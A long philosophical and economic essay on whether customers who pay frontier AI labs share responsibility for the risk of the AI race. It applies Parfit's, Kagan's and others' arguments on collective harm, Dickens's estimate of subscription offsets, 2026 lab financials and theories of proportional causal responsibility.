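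Parfit thought it was also a mistake to judge an act only by the difference it makes on its own. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

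Parfit then had to say who belongs to the group. The man would have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit's rule picks out the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here is the two shooters.

Under this rule, the set for the $25 million project consists of the bank and the hospital group. If both left, the lab would have only $20 million and the project would stop. No other pair could stop it by leaving. The university is not in the set, although it supplied a fifth of the money.

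With many small buyers, the rule doesn't pick out anyone in particular. Suppose a million subscribers pay $100 each and the project needs $60 million. Any 400,001 of them could stop it by leaving, and there is no reason to choose one such group over another. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. His solution is that someone who believes a group of helpers is already large enough has no moral reason to join it.

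To examine harm that comes in tiny pieces, Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one press, but together the presses cause agony. He held that, roughly, each torturer acts wrongly if the group causes suffering when enough members act and the most suffering when all do, and if each member knows this and expects enough others to act. Under a similar principle for risk, an executive who signs a prepaid contract with a reckless lab while believing that the race may kill millions might be acting wrongly, but a clinic that doesn't know which model is inside its software would not be.

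This supports criticising buyers whose payments make no difference on their own, but it doesn't show what percentage of the responsibility each one bears. Parfit thought each of the thousand torturers acts just as wrongly as someone who tortures one victim alone.

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can't accept any of this. If one shooter holds fire, the victim still dies and only who does the killing changes, which shouldn't matter to a consequentialist. Ben Eggleston replied that it could matter to how we judge a person's conduct even if it doesn't make the outcome better or worse. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, finds this reply unconvincing and argues instead that a consequentialist can condemn each shot for its own causal role, since each was sufficient to kill, without giving any weight to merely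 belonging to a group.

Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, also accused Parfit of contradicting himself by holding that the fifth rescuer's participation counts for nothing while the second shooter's participation makes the shot wrong. Petersson answers that participation could count for something without being worth twenty lives. That removes the contradiction but leaves open how much participation counts, which a rule for dividing responsibility must specify.

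In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) gave up the appeal to sets of acts and conceded that "the mistake was mine". He argued that to decide who belongs to a harmful group, we often have to ask whose acts have real effects, so we might as well judge the acts one by one. Two people who each shoot without knowing about the other are both to blame, because each had reason to believe that their own shot would kill. On this approach, we should ask what a buyer could reasonably expect its payment to do. Parfit added that counting each person as producing a share of the total is acceptable only when the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect, which is the effect of adding one more act.

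### One American's share of climate harm

The philosopher John Nolt used shares in 2011 to estimate how much harm an average American does by emitting greenhouse gases. He wanted to counter the habit of dismissing personal emissions as trivial. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, summarises the calculation. Nolt supposed that climate change will cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years, and that an average American is responsible for about one two-billionth of that harm:

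2,000,000,000 people × 1/2,000,000,000 = 1 person

On this estimate, an average American therefore does as much harm as someone who causes the suffering or death of one person. The spending-share rule has the same form, but it uses dollars instead of emissions and divides up a risk instead of an expected harm.

Kawall objects that being responsible for a tiny part of the harm to two billion people is not the same as harming one person. Parfit would probably have sided with Nolt. In one of his examples, a thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men are intensely thirsty. Someone who pours a pint into a cart that serves all the men gives each of them a thousandth of a pint, and Parfit thought this just as good as carrying the whole pint to one man. He allowed that blame can differ, because it may take more brutality to hurt one person badly than to hurt a thousand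 people slightly.

A more serious problem is that Nolt's figure is an average. In *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, Gesang objects to a calculation of this kind, which multiplies total harm by a share of total emissions, because it ignores how likely the emissions are to have any effect. Even if every emission has some effect, a tonne added to a warm atmosphere might do more damage than the average tonne did.

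Researchers have estimated the marginal harm of carbon emissions. IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person* reports a 2021 analysis that found one more person dies for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted above the 2020 rate. About three and a half Americans emit that much in their lifetimes, so each American accounts for about 0.29 deaths over the next century. This figure isn't directly comparable with Nolt's, which covers a much longer period and includes suffering as well as death.

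The effect of one person's emissions also depends on what everyone else does. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, but by about half a year if the response is moderately strong. Nolt's shortcut is still easier to defend for carbon than for AI, because warming is roughly proportional to total emissions and nobody has found a similar relationship between race risk and revenue.

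### Dividing credit after the event

The best reply to Parfit is that he and the defenders of shares are answering different questions. This reply came up in an argument about charity, after the philosopher Leif Wenar asked whether someone who pays for a mosquito net deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria, when other people invented the net and the boy's mother chose to use it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, accused Wenar of the error that Parfit had exposed in 1984. A reader replied that Wenar was talking about how to divide credit fairly, while Parfit's argument is about how to choose between actions.

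The distinction weakens one of the post's own examples, in which a donor pays $100 to have medicine delivered to a dying patient. The share-of-the-total view credits the donor with saving half a life if a person delivers the medicine, but a whole life if a robot does. This is silly as advice on which courier to hire, but it is a sensible way to divide thanks, because a person can deserve thanks and a robot (at least a simple one) can't.

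The rescue missions also look different afterward, when there is a reward to divide. Suppose the miners' town promised $100,000 and five people stood on a platform that needed four. Giving each of them $20,000 seems fair. If the town instead paid each person for the difference they made, all five would get nothing, because the other four would have been enough. Had there been only four rescuers, the town would owe each of them the full $100,000, or $400,000 in total.

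A buyer can face both questions. Suppose the project in the earlier example needs $60 million, and the hospital group is deciding whether to renew its contract. Going by its share, the group would expect leaving to remove 1.8 points of risk, but leaving would remove none. Now suppose the buyers paid, the project caused $1 billion of damage, and a court wants the buyers to cover it. If the court charged each buyer for the difference it made, the bank would owe everything and the others nothing. If the project had needed only $25 million, nobody would owe anything, and if it had needed $90 million, each buyer would owe the full billion. Dividing the damages by spending, into $500 million, $300 million and $200 million, looks much more reasonable.

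So the reply works for a bill or a reward, but not for blame, which has no fixed total. Parfit's two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would. The reply also gives a reason to divide the bill, but doesn't show that spending should set the shares. If the bank knew about the project and the hospital group had unknowingly bought the model as part of other software, a court might reasonably charge the bank more than half.

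Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that buyers can't work out what to do next from their share of responsibility. Carbon accountants make a similar distinction between attributional and consequential accounts. When a catastrophe hasn't happened yet, deciding what to do next is more urgent than dividing responsibility.

### When the expected difference equals the share

A buyer rarely knows whether its payment will make a difference, so it has to consider the probability that it will. Under some conditions, the expected difference equals the average share.

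Suppose a lab orders computing power in $1 billion blocks, one for each full $1 billion of annual demand for its models. One customer pays $10 million a year. If demand is $7.5 billion, the lab orders seven blocks, and it would still order seven if this customer left. But if demand is $7.004 billion, the customer's departure would reduce it to $6.994 billion, and the lab would order only six.

The customer makes a difference only when total demand is less than $10 million above a whole number of billions. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere within a block, the chance of this is $10 million ÷ $1 billion, or 1 in 100. The customer's expected effect is therefore

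1/100 × $1 billion = $10 million of computing power

which is the same as if the lab had responded smoothly to every dollar. The size of the blocks doesn't matter. With blocks of $5 billion, the customer would have a 1 in 500 chance of triggering an order five times as large.

This argument comes from *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011), which applies it to buying chicken. A butcher might order another 25 chickens only after customers have bought 25. A shopper buying one chicken then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer, which is one chicken in expectation. The shopper doesn't need to know the order size, because it cancels out.

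Kagan shows that the 25th shopper isn't always the only one who makes a difference. If shoppers buy 75 chickens in a day, every one of them can say that the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer without their purchase, but if they buy 67, none of them can. Similarly, when demand for the lab's models is $7.004 billion, every customer who pays more than $4 million has made a billion-dollar difference. If we calculate the customers' differences afterwards, they add up to either far more than the lab ordered or nothing, whereas the expected differences of many small customers, calculated beforehand, add up to roughly the right total.

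The same holds for risk if every block is equally dangerous. Suppose each block adds 0.1 percentage points of race risk, so seven blocks add 0.7 points. The customer's expected effect is 1/100 × 0.1 = 0.001 points. Its share of spending is $10 million out of about $7 billion, or about 1/700, and 1/700 of 0.7 points is also 0.001 points.

Parfit counted it as a third mistake to dismiss such a small chance as too small to matter. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a component would fail disastrously on a given day, there would soon be a disaster, because reactors have many components and run for many days. A very small chance also matters when very many people could die. A payment that raised the probability of human extinction by one in a hundred million would cause about 80 deaths in expectation.

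Kagan himself rejects making each of *n* people responsible for 1/*n* of a harm. He calls this "creative bookkeeping" because a person's share has no particular connection with what that person's act changed. On his view, a buyer may use its share of spending as an estimate of its expected effect only until it has better information.

### When they come apart

A buyer may well have better information about whether their purchase will make a difference. Kagan imagines a reliable informant who tells a shopper that other people will buy exactly 66 chickens that day. The shopper would then know that buying a 67th would change nothing.

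Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this sort of knowledge is common and that people can have it without an informant. His example is a man who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them and got rid of the rest. He would print 25,000 next month only if he sold more than 18,000 this month. One more sale could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but the chance of that would have to be 1 in 5,000 for the expected effect to be one shirt. Given his sales history, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

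A lab would be in a similar position if it had enough computing power for $10 billion of demand, expected no more than $8 billion, and planned to order more only if demand passed $9 billion. A $10 million customer would then have an expected effect far below its share. But if demand were known to be $8.995 billion, a new $10 million contract would certainly trigger the next billion-dollar order, a hundred times what the customer paid.

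Norcross, who had made an argument like Kagan's about eating meat, replied in 2020 that objections based on complicated supply chains fail. Even if such an objection partly succeeded for AI, it might not help buyers much. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could kill everyone would still have a strong reason not to pay, even if the expected effect of paying were a tenth of the average.

Budolfson also describes an unwelcome consequence of judging buyers only by the difference they make. Factory farmers could deliberately raise and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase affected the number. Their customers would then bear no responsibility, because the farmers had behaved even worse. A lab could free its customers of responsibility in the same way by building far more computing capacity than it needed.

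Even a buyer with no special information can misjudge their expected effect if the lab doesn't respond to demand as a butcher does. A butcher orders roughly what he sells because he wants neither empty shelves nor rotting stock. Suppose a lab would buy $10 billion of computing power with investors' money regardless of demand, plus $1 billion for each $1 billion of demand. With demand of $7 billion, it buys $17 billion of computing power, or $2.43 per dollar of revenue, but an extra dollar of revenue adds only one dollar of computing power. If each dollar of computing power is equally risky, dividing all of the lab's risk among its customers overstates their expected effect by a factor of 2.4.

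The risk may not grow in proportion to computing power. Suppose it grows with the square of the number of blocks, so that one block adds 0.01 points and seven add 0.49. The average block accounts for 0.07 points, but going from six blocks to seven adds 0.13. The $10 million customer's expected effect is 0.0013 points, nearly twice its share of 0.0007. Shapley values wouldn't show this difference, since they roughly match spending shares in such a case.

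Someone else might also take the buyer's place. If a lab has more demand than it can serve, the capacity one customer gives up goes to the next in the queue, so the departing customer's spending made no difference, like the fifth rescuer's help.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky raised a deeper objection in a reply to Kagan. The argument from triggers works only if some act makes things worse. Kagan thinks there always is one, because he denies that many acts could together cause a noticeable harm if none of them made a noticeable difference. Nefsky argues that in some cases there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful, and that in those cases expected effects can't explain why anyone should refrain.

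Parts of the AI race do look like this, since there is probably no exact dollar at which healthy competition turns into recklessness. But the probability of catastrophe can rise very slightly without crossing any such line, and Parfit pointed out that a very small chance can't plausibly be called no chance, even if an imperceptible benefit can plausibly be called no benefit. Nefsky's objection is therefore stronger against blaming a buyer for making the labs reckless than against saying that the buyer's payment made a catastrophe slightly more likely.

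## What an extra dollar paid to a lab does

Kagan's butcher orders about as many chickens as he sells, but a frontier lab's spending follows its sales much more loosely. Anthropic spent $2.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and 92 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A buyer can't tell from either average how much more the lab would spend if it earned one more dollar, because that depends mostly on what the lab is short of.

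### Sales as evidence for investors

A dollar of sales can bring a lab more than a dollar if investors value the lab more highly because of it. In *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, a forum discussion about large language models such as ChatGPT, a commenter guessed that OpenAI gains more from showing growth and "willingness to pay" than from the subscription money. A commenter in *A bet on OpenAI having better models in the future* argued that OpenAI probably wouldn't circulate five-year revenue projections if investors didn't care about them.

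Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its annualised revenue in October was $80 billion, by Sacra's figures, so investors valued the company at about $19 for each dollar of annual sales. But an extra dollar of sales wouldn't necessarily have added $19 to the valuation, because investors were paying for future sales. According to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), even an earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Current sales matter to such investors mainly as evidence about 2030, and a contract that everyone expected gives them no new evidence.

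A revenue surprise can change a lab's market value by many times its own size. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, or $72 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion. If sales had come in $2 billion below expectations, each missing dollar would have cost Anthropic $36 of market value.

One commenter on *Cancelling GPT subscription* suggested that each subscriber raises OpenAI's ability to make money by one divided by the number of subscribers. On that view, if a lab worth $500 billion had 50 million subscribers, each would account for $10,000 of its value. This figure is again a share of the total, and it almost certainly far overstates how much one cancellation would reduce the lab's value, because investors would never notice one subscriber leaving.

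A higher valuation also doesn't have to bring in more capital. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so a share price one dollar higher would have raised another $1.1 billion. But the company could have sold fewer shares and raised the same amount. Its existing owners would then have kept a larger part of the company, and it would have had no extra money for computers.

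### When the lab isn't short of money

Investors may be willing to supply whatever money customers don't. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic's offering drew strong demand. The offering and a private share sale together raised $119.5 billion, on top of the roughly $132 billion Anthropic already held. The business was also bringing in more cash than it used. For a lab in this position, an extra dollar from a customer may sit in the bank or let the lab sell a dollar less of stock later.

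Computing power is scarcer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus called the market for it "intensely competitive". Suppose a lab uses 60,000 chips to serve customers and 40,000 to develop new models, and new customers arrive who need another 5,000. If the lab takes those chips from development, work on its next model slows, at least for now. If it instead raises prices until some existing customers leave, it earns more with the same chips. Another way to free up chips is to close a product, as OpenAI did with its video generator, Sora, moving the computing power to coding and business products, according to Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*.

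Higher income helps a lab outbid its rivals for chips. But if chip makers are already producing all they can, the higher bid moves chips from one lab to another and raises their price. The industry gets more computing power only when the chip makers expand, which may take years.

### Bills the lab has to pay anyway

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed seven large contracts for computing and equipment worth $630 billion, and that it can't cancel 70% of that. Much of this computing power will arrive whether or not any particular customer renews. But Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimates that its annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

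A hypothetical lab has no savings and owes $100 billion next year. It has a 90% chance of selling $130 billion of services, in which case investors will fund anything else it wants and an extra dollar of sales changes nothing. It has a 10% chance of selling only $80 billion and investors losing interest. It would then have to cut $20 billion from research, and each extra dollar of sales would save a dollar of research. An extra dollar of sales therefore raises expected research spending by 10 cents. If the bad outcome had a 50% chance, the increase would be 50 cents. Customers' money matters most when the boom is faltering, and Anthropic's reserves make that less of a concern for now.

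These bills also give a lab more reason to race, because it needs to keep its customers to pay them. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a forum post, argues that customers can easily switch between labs, so a lab that can't offer the cheapest models has to keep offering the best ones. A buyer who switches to whichever model is best probably puts more pressure on the labs than a loyal buyer who spends the same amount.

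### A sale taken from a rival

In early 2026, users boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* describes revenue moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose paid subscribers had more than doubled that year.

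Moving a $20 subscription from one lab to the other changes neither the two labs' combined revenue nor the buyer's share of it, so it can affect the race only by changing which lab has the money. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, moving money to the leading lab lowers the risk, and moving it to a lab that is catching up raises it.

It is unclear whether people who pay nothing help or hurt a lab by using its product. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a commenter with no subscription asked whether to stop using the free version. Leaving would save OpenAI computing power, but it might make investors less confident.

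### Dickens's estimate

Michael Dickens tried to put a number on the harm of a payment. Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, estimates how much a customer would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel it out. Here is the calculation with the midpoint of each range:

1. One dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a lab's valuation, as it does for a typical startup. (Anthropic was then worth 36 times its revenue, but Dickens puts most of that down to hopes for future products.)
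2. Labs raise 5% to 20% of their valuation as capital, which they spend. At 12.5%, an extra $7 of valuation leads to about 88 cents of extra spending.
3. AI companies will spend $66 billion in 2026, so 88 cents is about 13 trillionths of the total.
4. AI safety work receives $30 million to $100 million a year, and 10 to 100 times as much would offset all the harm the companies do. The midpoints are $65 million and 55 times, which gives $3.6 billion. Thirteen trillionths of $3.6 billion is about 5 cents.

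Dickens used a range of possible values for the uncertain inputs and got a median of 6 cents per dollar spent, but a mean of 87 cents. Multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to pull the mean above the median, because the product is very large in the few cases where they all happen to be high. For example, if a customer needed to donate 6 cents per dollar in nine cases out of ten and $8.16 in the tenth, the median would be 6 cents and the mean 87 cents.

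The mean of 87 cents depends on extreme cases. The highest figures Dickens mentions (36 times revenue, 20% raised as capital, and 100 times $100 million) give a result of $1.09. Half of the results are 6 cents or less, so some of the others must be well above $1.09 to bring the mean up to 87 cents.

It may not be the right amount to donate, either. Suppose offsetting all the harm is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $10 billion. The average is $5.5 billion, but a donor who wants to cancel the harm on average can give as if the cost were $1.8 billion, because each dollar offsets ten times as much harm if the lower figure is right.

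The model starts with the difference a payment makes, but its result is a share of the total cost of offsetting all the harm. It divides the extra spending by the industry's spending and multiplies the result by that cost, which assumes that every dollar the industry spends is equally harmful. The calculation also treats all labs alike, although Dickens acknowledges that paying Anthropic might be good if it is the least dangerous lab.

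The model also omits the payment itself, counting only the capital that the payment attracts. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If a lab spent the other 85 cents on development, the donation would rise from about 5 cents to 9.

### The same calculation with 2026 figures

Dickens based the $66 billion on what three labs raised in 2025: $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for xAI. He assumed that these labs accounted for half of the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, not $66 billion.

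Even that estimate looks too low. Anthropic's operating expenses will be about $52 billion in 2026 if the last quarter matches the third. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025 and have probably risen since. If the two labs spend $86 billion and account for half of the industry's spending, the industry spends $172 billion.

Repeating Dickens's method with money raised in 2026 gives a much higher figure. Anthropic raised about $215 billion that year. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The method converts these sums into about $550 billion of spending a year. That is surely too high, because SpaceX also spends money on rockets and Anthropic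 has yet to spend most of its money.

The assumption that labs raise 5% to 20% of their valuation has held up better. OpenAI's round was 14% of its valuation, and Anthropic's sales of shares in May and November were 7% and 8%. The table uses the $172 billion estimate, then replaces Dickens's valuation and capital figures with those from Anthropic's listing:

| | Dickens's midpoints | With 2026 spending | With Anthropic's listing too | If the offset cost also grows with spending |
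|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | $7 | $7 | $19 | $19 |
| Part raised as capital | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8% | 8% |
| Extra spending per dollar | $0.88 | $0.88 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Industry spending | $66 billion | $172 billion | $172 billion | $172 billion |
| Cost of offsetting all harm | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Donation per dollar | 5 cents | 2 cents | 3 cents | 8 cents |

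Updating only the spending figure cuts the donation by more than half, because everyone else is spending more. A bigger race seems unlikely to make each payment to it less harmful, so in the last column the cost of offsetting the harm rises with the industry's spending.

The weakest input is the cost of making AI safer through donations, which Dickens calls the hardest to estimate. He also admits that money alone can't make AI safe. The effect of revenue on valuation is a guess too, and so is the figure of half for the two largest labs' share of the industry. Companies' accounts can improve the estimates of spending and capital raised, but not the estimate of how much safety a donation buys.

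### A dollar for a dollar

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, chose a simpler one-to-one ratio in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023). He planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and to give $240 each to MIRI and GovAI, which works on AI governance. He had no principled reason for matching the amounts, except that one-to-one is a natural ratio for people to settle on. He wanted partly to show others that he took the problem seriously, and a round number suits that purpose. Dickens also ended up at one-to-one, by rounding 87 cents up to a dollar.

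A commenter called TheoC thought that even this was too little, because AI safety lacked ideas and talent more than money. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI had already commented that his organisation expected a shortage of money to hold it back. Both comments concern what donations achieve, so two people who agree on the harm of a subscription could still disagree about the offset.

Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, thought one subscription did negligible harm. TheoC answered that a tiny contribution to an enormous catastrophe can still be large in absolute terms. Nanda accepted this in principle, but pointed out that a greater danger also makes safety work more valuable, so a subscription remains trivial compared with a donation or a job in the field. That is a good argument about where to put one's effort, but it doesn't show that the payment is harmless.

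Other forum users proposed much smaller offsets. One suggested $10 a year for a $20 monthly subscription, or about 4 cents per dollar, and another put the figure below 5 cents. The first user had not calculated the number, but suggested doing so by assuming that a 1% rise in safety spending cancels a 1% rise in spending on more powerful AI. With Dickens's figures of $65 million for safety and $66 billion for more powerful AI, the offset would be a tenth of a cent per dollar. Dickens's midpoint estimate is much higher, mainly because it assumes that safety spending would have to be 55 times larger to cancel the harm.

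A payment might even reduce the risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* argued that steady income from products could make OpenAI less reckless by freeing it from impatient venture investors. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because labs have since promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and need their sales to keep growing.

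### How close a spending share comes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 90 cents per dollar of revenue on everything other than computing for customers. A spending share in effect assigns each buyer this average. The extra spending that one more dollar causes could be quite different:

| What happens to an extra dollar of sales | Extra spending | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
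| It replaces investors' money or stays in the bank | $0 | 0 |
| The lab spends what is left after serving the customer | $0.85 | 0.9 times |
| It also attracts capital at Dickens's midpoints | $1.73 | 1.9 times |
| It also attracts capital at the rates of Anthropic's listing | $2.35 | 2.6 times |

For a lab with as much cash as Anthropic had in late 2026, the true figure is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, so a buyer's share of spending probably overstates how much extra spending that buyer causes. If danger grew with the square of the industry's spending, the effect on risk would be twice as large as the table suggests, up to about five times the average.

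These uncertainties mostly cancel out when comparing customers of the same lab, because an extra dollar has roughly the same effect whether a bank or a hospital group pays it. A customer who spends twice as much therefore probably makes about twice the difference, except when a contract can shift investors' expectations. Spending shares are a poor measure of the difference made when comparing customers of different labs, because the same dollar could narrow the leader's advantage if paid to one lab and widen it if paid to another.

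## Whether responsibility grows with causal contribution

Among one lab's customers, a buyer who pays twice as much probably makes about twice the difference. To conclude that this buyer is also twice as responsible, the spending-share rule has to assume that responsibility is proportional to contribution. It also assumes that the buyers' shares of responsibility add up to the whole. Philosophers have tested both assumptions, mostly with examples about assassins and polluters, and several accept proportionality but deny that the shares must add up to the whole.

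### Causing something together

In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) distinguish two readings of sentences like "The gas leak and the short circuit caused the fire." On one reading, each event caused the fire, just as "Alice and Bob are asleep" means that each of them is asleep. On the other, the events caused it together, just as people can surround a tree together although nobody surrounds it alone.

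If each cause simply causes the effect, responsibility can't be divided by causal contribution. A bank, a hospital group and a university that paid for a dangerous project each caused it, and any difference in their responsibility must come from something else, such as what they knew. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman prefers the view that causes bring about an effect together, which leaves room for shares. In *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), he holds that a group of events causes an outcome if together they were enough to bring it about in the circumstances and none of them was superfluous. An event is a cause if it belongs to such a group.

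Suppose again that the bank pays a lab $50 million, the hospital group $30 million and the university $20 million. The groups depend on how much money the project needs:

| Money the project needs | Groups that were just enough |
|---|---|
| $25 million | Bank alone; hospital group alone |
| $60 million | Bank and hospital group; bank and university |
| $90 million | All three |

At $25 million, the bank and the hospital group each caused the project by itself, so each contributed 100%. The university contributed nothing, just as Parfit's rule left it out of the group. At $60 million there are two groups, and the contributions within each add up to 100%, or 200% in all. There is a single total to divide only at $90 million.

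Kaiserman divides the total within a group by how close each event came to being enough on its own:

contribution of a cause = chance of the outcome given that cause ÷ sum of these chances for every cause in the group

If a fire was 90% likely given the gas leak and 10% likely given the short circuit, the leak contributed 90%. To apply the formula to the $90 million project, suppose that the three buyers decide independently and that some are more likely to sign than others:

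| | Chance of signing | Chance of the project if this buyer signs | Contribution | Spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 90% | 50% × 10% = 5% | 8% | 50% |
| Hospital group | 50% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 15% | 30% |
| University | 10% | 90% × 50% = 45% | 76% | 20% |

The university contributed the most, even though it paid the least, because it was the least likely of the three buyers to sign. If all three had been equally likely to sign, each would have contributed a third. Under this formula, the size of a payment affects a buyer's contribution only if it changes the probabilities.

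Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that wrongdoers should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. If the project did $1 billion of damage, each buyer contributed a third and only the bank had acted wrongly, the bank would owe $333 million and the victims would bear the rest. So even for compensation, which has a fixed loss to cover, the shares people owe might not add up to the total.

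### Two assassins and four debtors

Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, states the proportionality principle in its usual form: other things equal, a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. She describes two cases that make the principle hard to apply. In the first, which resembles Parfit's two shooters, two assassins who are unaware of each other each fire a bullet that would have been enough to kill the victim. The second case is the same except that the victim is unusually hardy, so it takes both bullets to kill him. The puzzle is whether an assassin is more responsible in one case than in the other.

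If contributing means producing the result, the assassins with the ordinary victim contributed more, because each did all that was needed to kill him, while each of the others did only half. If it means that the result depended on them, the assassins with the hardy victim contributed more, because either could have saved him by not firing. Bernstein supports this second answer with five soldiers whose weapon launches only if all five press their buttons. One refuses, a group of children survives, and that soldier seems to be the hero. She concludes that the principle is indeterminate because it doesn't specify which notion of contribution to use.

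Buyers of AI face the same ambiguity. For the bank and the hospital group, a $25 million project is like the ordinary victim and a $90 million project is like the hardy one. They pay the same amount in both cases and probably don't know which one they are in. Bernstein calls this "proportionality luck", because something outside a person's control determines how large their contribution was.

In one of Bernstein's examples, Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $300 each, two others owe him $500 each, and all four have promised to pay by the start of the month. None of them does, and Joe loses his home. Bernstein finds it intuitive that the friends who owed $500 are more responsible.

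That seems right, but the amounts may not be the reason. Any two of the friends could have covered the rent except the two who owed $300, so a $500 debt was more useful to Joe. If the rent had been $600, any two friends could have covered it and none could have alone, so the four would have been interchangeable. The friends who owed $500 would still have broken a larger promise, but it is hard to see why they would be 67% more responsible for the eviction.

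### Measuring contribution by sufficiency

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, defend the proportionality principle by choosing one of the two notions. They measure a contribution by how close it came to being sufficient for the outcome. Their examples involve companies that dump chemicals into a river where ten units will wipe out a species of fish. The table treats closeness to sufficiency as the fraction of the lethal dose that company A supplied, and compares it with A's fraction of everything dumped, which is the counterpart of a spending share:

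| Units dumped | A's fraction of the lethal dose | A's fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A 10 | 100% | 100% |
| A 9, B 1 | 90% | 90% |
| A 5, B 5 | 50% | 50% |
| A 10, B 10 | 100% | 50% |
| A 10, B 10, C 10 | 100% | 33% |

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs use the second row to argue against measuring how necessary each contribution was. The fish would have survived if either A's nine units or B's one had been missing, so a measure of necessity treats the two companies alike, even though A seems much more responsible. They draw another argument from the last two rows. A did the same thing in both, and they think it absurd that A's responsibility should shrink because C added more poison.

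This partly supports the spending-share rule. If customers' payments just cover the cost of a dangerous project, a buyer's spending share equals its fraction of the money the project needs. If customers pay twice what the project needs, the buyer's spending share is only half that fraction. The rule therefore works poorly for a lab with a lot of spare cash.

Closeness to sufficiency implies that the assassins with the ordinary victim contributed more. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs argue that the opposite answer is appealing because each assassin with the hardy victim could have prevented the death alone and deserves extra blame for failing to, not because each contributed more. They add a case in which an assassin with an ordinary victim could also have stopped the other from shooting. That assassin seems more to blame than one who could only have chosen not to shoot, although both fired the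 same sort of bullet.

This saves the principle by limiting it to comparisons between people who are otherwise equal, including in their power to prevent the harm. If the project needs $60 million, the bank can stop it by leaving, but the hospital group and the university can't. The principle then doesn't settle how responsible the bank is compared with the others, which is what a spending share is supposed to measure.

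### Whether causation comes in degrees

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for degrees of causation at all. In 2020 Carolina Sartorio used a pair of cases like Bernstein's to argue that how close a cause comes to being necessary conflicts with how close it comes to being sufficient, and that no general rule settles which matters for moral responsibility. Huzeyfe Demirtas defended degrees of causation in 2022, partly because researchers seem to rely on them when they ask, for example, which policy contributed most to the spread of COVID-19.

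Demirtas also separates causing part of an outcome from being part of its cause. If Suzy picks 600 apples and Billy picks 400, Suzy caused 60% of the harvest, and we can identify which apples she picked. A death can't be divided into parts that different people caused. The money a lab collects is like the harvest, since each buyer supplied an identifiable number of dollars. A catastrophe that those dollars help to cause is more like a death. Even if it does $100 billion of damage, no particular building burned because of the bank's money.

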